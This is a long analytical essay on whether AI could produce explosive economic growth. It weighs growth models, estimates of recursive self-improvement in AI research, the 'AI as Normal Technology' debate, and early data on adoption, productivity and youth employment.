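In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy of many sectors in which a discovery in one makes research easier in others. They find that growth becomes explosive if this technological loop and the economic loop are together strong enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite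 output.

The small figure for other sectors is the surprising part of this result because it suggests that explosive growth could begin before robots work on every building site and in every hospital. But the simulation assumes fully automated software research, which nobody has achieved, and doesn't estimate how likely it is to be achieved.

### What if 90% of tasks became nearly free?

The main argument against explosive growth is that tasks AI can't do would limit output, however well it did the rest. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses, and a builder with free blueprints still needs electricians. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

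How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless. At 1, people spend the same share of their income on each task, however cheap it becomes. Below 1, a task's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, and even an unlimited supply of some tasks raises output by only a limited amount.

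Suppose machines make 90% of tasks, measured by cost, almost free. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − 0.9))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)) = 10^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

They set *σ* at 0.3, which makes the exponent about 0.43. Output then rises to only about 2.7 times its original level, even though the economy gets nine-tenths of its tasks done for almost nothing.

This calculation assumes that people whose work is automated don't move to other tasks. In reality, they would look for jobs in the remaining tenth of tasks. If every task had used the same amount of labour and everyone moved, each remaining task would have ten times as many workers, and output would rise by a further factor of ten, to 27 times its original level.

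| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Output multiplied by, if workers stay put | If workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 37 | 370 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The middle column is the better guide to the first few years, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Over several decades the right-hand column is more realistic. Spread over thirty years, a 27-fold increase is about 12% a year, which is far below 30% but far above any rate the United States has sustained for that long. So even with the low value of *σ* that sceptics prefer, weak links don't rule out growth beyond the historical record if automation happens fast enough.

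Something similar has happened before, but slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people fell from 67% to 19%. By the formula for workers who move, that change made labour about six times as effective. The gain was spread over 73 years, so it averaged only about 2.5% a year.

The best evidence that *σ* is below 1 comes from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Most studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers also find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit for *σ*.

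But none of this settles whether *σ* is 0.3 or 0.6, which in the table is the difference between a 27-fold and a 370-fold increase. Past data also come from small price changes, and nobody has observed how firms would rearrange their work if most mental tasks cost almost nothing.

### How long would the weak links last?

People who expect explosive growth can accept all of this and reply that weak links hold growth back only until someone automates them. At *σ* = 0.3, if workers move to the remaining tasks, going from 90% automation to 99% brings a second 27-fold increase in output. Jones and Tonetti largely agree. In their model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They found that this feedback eventually overcomes the weak links unless some tasks always require people.

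The model has two versions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

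The second version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year. American income per head hasn't grown that fast on average since then, so machines in general are evidently not yet improving as computers did. If AI does make them improve that way, it would happen later than the model's dates.

The slow version is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on a more precise estimate of the whole economy's feedback than any economist can make. Jones and Tonetti calculate the overall strength of that feedback, for which 1 is again the threshold, and get 0.95. At that strength, growth in income per person eventually climbs to 19% a year, though this takes far longer than a century. By the same formula, a strength of 0.90 would lead to 9% and 0.80 to 4%, while anything above 1 would be explosive.

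The data behind the model are also weak. To measure how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. That would remove most of the evidence that automation drove past growth, and with it the reason to project that process forward.

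They also tried three assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth ends up at 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow version of the model, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

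Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because breaking a single link can stop the whole chain. AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP, but one malicious user could do enormous damage with it by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Limits on research

Research has weak links too. An AI company's researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. Tadepalli reports that estimates of how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power range from not at all to very easily. If they can't make up for it at all, an explosion driven by software alone would stall almost immediately.

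Other experiments take time whatever the budget. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner, and regulators will probably want its results however capable the drug's designer was. New power stations and chip factories require land, materials and permits. These delays slow invention itself, and institutions can then slow the use of a technology long after the research is finished.

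Researchers also can't run every experiment at once, because one often depends on the outcome of another. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* addresses this problem. Forecasts of an explosion usually compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. But those figures come from a period when companies added people by the thousand. If AI suddenly provided the equivalent of millions of researchers, much of the extra effort might duplicate work, and *λ* would be lower than the historical record suggests.

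Advocates have replies to most of these points. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, as well as increasing the number of researchers, so a fixed stock of chips can support more tests each year. Davidson and Halperin's group find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough. That is a fair answer for bottlenecks AI can learn to handle, such as writing code or designing a trial, but a weaker one for the five-year trial, which is limited by time.

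### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The strongest claims about feedback concern AI research, because it involves little physical work and the companies that do it get each new model first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts *r* above 1. If so, the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, using the same chips.

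Tadepalli objects that this approach treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much research it does with a given amount of computing power.

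An explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the artificial workforce never grows. Each kind of progress has its own value of *r*, and both values must exceed 1.

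Tadepalli estimates efficiency gains mainly from how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen. Combining this with three estimates based on the cost of training models, he finds that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth, measured in logarithms, is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely over the threshold, and the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52.

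Earlier estimates of the same kind of ratio also fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models, among others.

For capability he gets 3.45, which looks comfortable but depends on a bold assumption. He uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, and assumes that the lengths of METR's 96 tasks are representative of real research tasks. Each doubling of the length AI can handle would then automate 60% of the work people still do. After five doublings, which take less than two years at the pace since 2023, people would be left with 1% of their original work. It is hard to believe that the human part of research is disappearing that fast. METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable results, unlike deciding what to investigate.

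Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of his inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which would make an explosion less likely, and the possibility of AI with better judgement about research than any person, which would make it more likely.

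His most useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

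Tom Cunningham and colleagues use a similar distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and find that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with Tadepalli's results, because his conditions describe where current trends lead in the long run. People still did most AI research in the years his data cover, so the feedback would have been weak then even if an explosion lay ahead.

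AI companies publish their own measures. Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how much of each Claude had taken over. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February.

The rise is striking, but Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli notes that the company hasn't published the task list or the individual scores, so outsiders can't check the ratings. "Leads" still means working under human supervision.

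Even taken at face value, 26% implies a limited effect on speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and every researcher moved to the rest, research effort would multiply by at most 2.2 under Tadepalli's formula with *σ* at 0.61, or by 1.5 with *σ* at 0.3. A sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace would therefore be close to the most anyone could expect at this stage, and the company has not reported one. If the share later reached 90%, the limits would rise to 370 times and 27 times, as shown in the earlier table.

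### Where the two sides part

Like Cunningham (2025), O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap between growth forecasts mainly to different expectations about AI itself. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes it largely to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Coey's account fits the models better, since Jones and Tonetti still find slow growth for decades while accepting that machines might one day do everything.

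In the models, the disagreement comes down to a few numbers.

| Parameter | Value that favours slow growth | Value that favours fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.61 (GATE), with 0.83 at the top of its range |
| Share of tasks that always require people | 3% | None |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year, as in American business | 9.5 points a year, as in the computer industry |
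| Returns to AI research, counting efficiency only (threshold 1) | 0.45 | 2.52 |
| Computing power for experiments | Extra researchers can't make up for a shortage | Extra researchers can |

Better evidence could arrive soon for only some of these questions. AI companies already know how much computing power their models use for a given task, and publishing it could narrow the range of efficiency estimates within months. They could also test whether extra AI labour makes up for scarce chips by giving some projects more of it and less computing power. The elasticity of substitution will become clearer only as AI makes large parts of the economy's work cheap, and nobody can establish that a task will always require people until attempts to automate it have gone on for a long time.

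## Will institutions slow AI's effects whatever it can do?

After researchers finish an invention, organisations still have to put it to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this step will take most of the time. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve, because people, firms and laws change slowly.

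### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and still be a technology of the century. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that AI might match electricity or the industrial revolutions, but over "decades, not months or years". Mounk replied that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. The word "normal" invites misreading, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

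Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to build up gradually, as those of earlier technologies did, and they expect people to stay in control. They reject the idea that a machine could be far more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They argue that firms can control AI with methods engineers already use, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, and they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

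They offer this as both a prescription and a prediction, which makes the prediction harder to test. If people stay in control partly because regulators insist on it, the prediction depends on governments following the advice.

### A limit at every stage

The argument divides the path from research to economic effect into four stages. This table follows Narayanan's slides, which use software as the example.

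| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Models are less reliable than they are capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

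**Methods.** For decades, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This is the least convincing of their limits, given how fast models have improved since they wrote. But they say the rest of their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

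**Applications.** AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but it has to include driving on real roads, where errors can kill, and their development took over two decades. Office work is less dangerous, but much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

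Narayanan has since tried to measure the gap between capability and reliability. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he points out that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably at any task. A firm could leave the first kind of agent to do those tasks alone, but would have to check everything the second kind did. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

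Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because testers can't easily foresee how a complex model will fail. Another reason may be that complex models are not always much better at predicting what a person will do.

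**Adaptation** is the stage at which factory owners rebuilt their plants around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be the slowest stage for AI too. Individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform is more uncertain because many parties may have to agree. Their guide cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

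The two authors have kept this framework but qualified it. The original essay said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The guide explains that a system can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design, but concedes in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In the keynote, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as his example. This claim is weaker than the original, which was meant to hold however fast methods improved.

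Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would have sudden effects. He says a program that tried many small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked might count as self-improving without replacing the creativity of human researchers. New medicines would still have to wait for clinical trials. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay arguing from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

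### Reasons to expect faster change

Electricity had to reach each factory by wire, but a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people as soon as its developer releases it. The guide argues that having access to a model is different from using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

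This example also supports the other side. GPT-5 switched to the thinking model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this increased its use dramatically. People had apparently ignored the better models mainly because they had to select them. A product designer can remove an obstacle like that in a day, but redesigning a hospital's procedures or a country's liability law takes longer.

AI might also help with its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system could do some of the work of planning the new factory, retraining the workers and explaining to the owner why it was worth the money. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any given human task, including managing other AI systems, if developers paid enough people to record themselves doing it. That answers part of the argument about unwritten knowledge,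 but it works less well for tasks that an organisation does rarely, or for decisions that require someone to take legal responsibility.

Competition may speed up adoption, since a firm that waits thirty years to adopt a cheaper method may not survive that long. One reader commenting on Second Thoughts takes the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue as a sign that businesses are adopting AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recklessness also puts companies at a competitive disadvantage. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But regulators penalised recklessness in that industry. Social media companies faced fewer rules, and their harms were harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competition pushed these companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms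 in their feeds.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by Scott Alexander, makes the most detailed published case against the essay. It disputes six of the essay's theses, starting with slow diffusion. One exchange concerns how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Alexander answered that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that human ability depends on tools, which keep improving, and not on biology. Their reply doesn't show that forecasters are near the limit, which forecasting contests could test.

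Another critic, oliviahelens, writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong to doubt that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But she objects that they infer "AI is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually", although a change can begin gradually and still end somewhere new, as steam did. This objection is sound, because gradual effects in the 2020s would be weak evidence about the 2050s.

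### What both sides agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. They report that several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

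They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything people can do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. So Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that institutions will slow the effects of the AI they expect, not the effects of any AI, however capable.

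The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether developers can build strong AGI in a laboratory. *AI 2027* predicts that they probably will within the decade, and the median dates its team gave in November 2025 ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require long experience of real work, so slow adoption would also slow progress in capability. They expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

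Both groups thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores therefore wouldn't show which group is right. An AI that learned an unfamiliar job in an ordinary office, as a new employee does, would be much better evidence against the normal-technology view.

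### Software, where little stands in the way

Software development is a good test because programmers adopted AI exceptionally fast and need no regulator's permission to use it. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that the evidence already rules out the possibility that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of capability.

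They divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. AI speeds up writing the code, which Narayanan's keynote puts at perhaps one-third of the work. If AI made that third ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, a project would take 70% of its former time (⅔ + 1/30), so the same team could produce about 43% more software.

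But this arithmetic doesn't rule out mass layoffs. A company that wanted no more software than before could do the work with 30% fewer engineers. Narayanan's explanation for why companies haven't cut that far also depends on demand for software growing as it becomes cheaper. Demand has grown this way in the past, and he says employment in software grew something like 10,000-fold as programming tools improved. He also says every company he and Kapoor examined that blamed layoffs on AI was under financial pressure for other reasons.

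The essay's claim that AI "won't" replace engineers is stronger than this evidence supports. Narayanan says that adaptation, the stage with the largest effects, has not really started in software, so employment figures to date can't show how it will affect jobs. The claim also assumes that humans will still do the deciding and delivering, and theahura's point about AI managing other AI challenges that assumption.

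The case is also evidence against part of the thesis, because early adoption took only a few years where regulation was light and users could check the output. The remaining delay comes from the other two-thirds of the job and from the organisations around it. Those may take decades to change, but two or three years of experience with coding agents is too little to show that they will.

### Medicine, where the brakes are uneven

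Medicine is a field where institutions should slow AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital records software company Epic. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

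They use this failure to explain why AI spreads slowly in dangerous fields. But the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted the tool since 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review it, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites. Outside researchers tested the tool only after it had spread, whereas a safety brake should make testing come first.

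FDA approval is only a partial barrier, even where it applies. City Journal reports that the number of approved AI applications rose from roughly 40 to over 1,200 in ten years, most of them for reading scans. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the agency has no authority over administrative software, wellness apps or many tools that advise doctors. A mental-health chatbot can reach millions of people without its developer proving that it is safe. Developers may also update a tool weekly, so the version that doctors test in a conventional trial may no longer exist when the trial ends.

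The speed of adoption varies with the task. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, has put AI scribes, which write up notes from consultations, into forty hospitals. Doctors have been slower to consult AI about diagnoses. In a survey cited in the guide, about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion, up from 11% a year earlier. Those figures are old, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect malpractice law and professional codes to make doctors slower to use AI for decisions than for notes.

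Radiology is their best medical example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown, partly because cheaper scans increase demand. AI can substantially change a profession's daily work without reducing the number of people in it.

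Slow or partial adoption gives institutions time to learn about harm only if someone is collecting the results. The health policy centre Duke-Margolis (2026) warns that patients and families are often the first to detect a medical error, but usually can't see the AI tools that hospitals use. A faulty tool could therefore spread gradually for years without producing the evidence that regulators need.

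Law is different again, because making legal work cheaper can create more of it. Narayanan says in his keynote that AI makes lawsuits easier to file, so lawyers have more to do. If both sides use AI to produce longer arguments, they will have adopted it quickly, but neither client may be better off. Such fast adoption would add little to productivity, which supports the thesis's economic claim even where its claim about slow adoption is wrong.

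### What slow diffusion buys

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that a reader can accept their argument about the economy and reject the one about safety, since the two hardly overlap. That seems the right way to read them.

If AI replaces workers over thirty years rather than three, employers could dismiss far fewer people. Suppose AI eventually does the work of 30% of employees. Over thirty years, 1% of jobs would disappear each year. If people work for forty years, about 2.5% of them retire each year, so employers could in principle make the whole reduction by not replacing some of those who retire. Over three years, 10% of jobs would disappear each year, and employers would have to dismiss about three-quarters of the people whose jobs disappeared. Some occupations would shrink much faster than the average in either case, but a government would have far more time to retrain people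 and adjust taxes over thirty years.

Misuse needs far less time and far fewer people. A criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator, and can tolerate failures that a hospital couldn't. The unreliability that keeps AI out of hospitals therefore gives much less protection against misuse. If an AI-assisted attack succeeded only one time in ten, fifty independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

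Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences should be at the points where attacks arrive. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the email. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. These are good arguments against relying on the model to refuse. But many defenders are hospitals, banks and local governments, which by Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion will take years to adopt new tools. That delay could leave them exposed to attackers who adopt the tools at once. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to speed up useful adoption, but their account of institutions explains why that will be hard.

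Studying AI's diffusion is least useful for judging the risk of losing control of it. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that nobody would give an AI system important decisions until it had proved itself on less important ones, so dangerous systems would fail early. It classes catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers didn't intend, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision. The comparison supports doing the research, but it gives no reason to expect that the research will rule out catastrophic misalignment.

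The argument about gradual trust also depends on an outside customer deciding when to rely on a system. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has access to it, without involving a hospital board or licensing authority. A company that uses a model on its own code and computers is deploying AI while developing it, so the risks that the guide attributes to deployment, not development, can also arise during development.

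Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this in the joint statement in Asterisk. They still expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent an explosion in AI capabilities. But they agree with the *AI 2027* team that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, and that governments should watch for such an explosion inside AI companies. Figures on how many firms use AI would not reveal such an explosion.

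## What do the data so far show?

Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists can track how many American firms use AI, how much workers produce, whom companies hire and what AI companies spend and earn. A figure helps to place AI on Silver's scale only if it would probably differ between levels, and many figures would not. For example, electric motors supplied about 5% of American factory power in 1899, which was consistent with electricity becoming either a slightly better steam engine or a technology of the century.

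### Use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share that did at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026. From December to May, the share stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By July it was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

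Earlier figures aren't comparable because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the difference between the 3.7% that Employ America quotes for September 2023 and the 22% therefore comes from the change in wording.

The survey also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighted by employment, the 18% becomes 32%. Use by individuals is higher still, because many people use a chatbot whether or not their employer has adopted one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work by November 2025. Since then, two worker surveys listed on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* page show use rising towards 50%, and a third shows it falling.

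Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer and the internet did. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that about 39% of working-age Americans used it two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. But a computer in 1984 cost a household weeks of wages, whereas ChatGPT runs on devices people already own. A large number of users also doesn't imply a high level on Silver's scale. He ranks social media at 7, though it has billions of users, far more than ChatGPT's hundreds of millions.

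How intensively people use AI is more informative. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13% of working-age adults use it every day, and that the share of working hours involving it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, but if the share kept rising by roughly two percentage points a year, it would reach about 15% in 2030, between the 10% expected by the economists in Karger and colleagues' study and the 18% expected by LEAP's experts.

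These figures do count against the lowest forecasts of AI's effect. Filippucci and colleagues' low scenario assumed that 23% of firms would be using AI regularly after ten years, and the Census figure is already 22%. The Census figure includes firms that used AI only once in two weeks, which is a weaker standard than regular use, so it doesn't refute the scenario. But adoption would now have to almost stop for the scenario to hold.

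### Output

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the full year it grew by 2.1%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

The timing casts doubt on whether AI caused the increase of 0.7 percentage points. About three of those seven years came before ChatGPT, and productivity growth has slowed as AI use has risen. Productivity rose by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, and the latest annual figure is lower again. If AI had caused the increase, AI would already look like a technology of the century, because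 the increase is nearly as large as the one that computers and the internet brought in the late 1990s.

A single quarter of productivity data is close to useless for judging AI's effect. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reported a first estimate of 4.9% growth for the third quarter of 2025. Statisticians have just revised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as big as Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of what AI will add in a year.

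The productivity gains could also have a cause other than technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew almost as fast as before. New machines could have made that possible, but so could firms cutting surplus hours left over from a downturn. Capital growth slowed too, which is odd if firms were replacing people with machines. Horwich's article for the Minneapolis Fed, *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), adds that a measure of productivity adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment has been trending down since 2024.

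Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has updated Solow's remark about computers: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026). But AI use is probably still too light to show up in those data. Suppose AI raised output by a quarter in the 5.7% of working hours that involved it. Productivity in mid-2025 would then have been about 1.4% higher than without AI, or roughly half a point a year since ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth fell by more than half a point between 2024 and 2025, for reasons nobody has identified. The J-curve would also hold down measured productivity in these years. Unremarkable national figures are therefore about what one would expect whether AI is a technology of the decade or a technology of the century in its early years.

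Figures from inside companies avoid some of this noise. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own reports, and competition can push firms to pass savings on to customers before they show up as profit. Still, a year of heavier use should have raised the share reporting an effect on profit a little.

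Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If downloads didn't rise at all, the average release reached about a quarter fewer people than before. Weak links such as testing and deciding what to build could explain why releases rose less than coding activity. The shortfall in downloads is more troubling for optimists, because it suggests that some of the extra software wasn't worth much to anyone. The gap between activity and useful output would last at level 7 and should narrow at level 8 as firms reorganise, but a few years of data can't show whether it will narrow.

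### Work

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through the records of ADP, an American payroll company, and sort occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline result is that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, because there are now 89 of these workers for every 100 at the start, rather than 110.

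Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not to help them do the tasks themselves.

On the present measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm. Comparing them with the present figures may make the gap seem to have grown very quickly.

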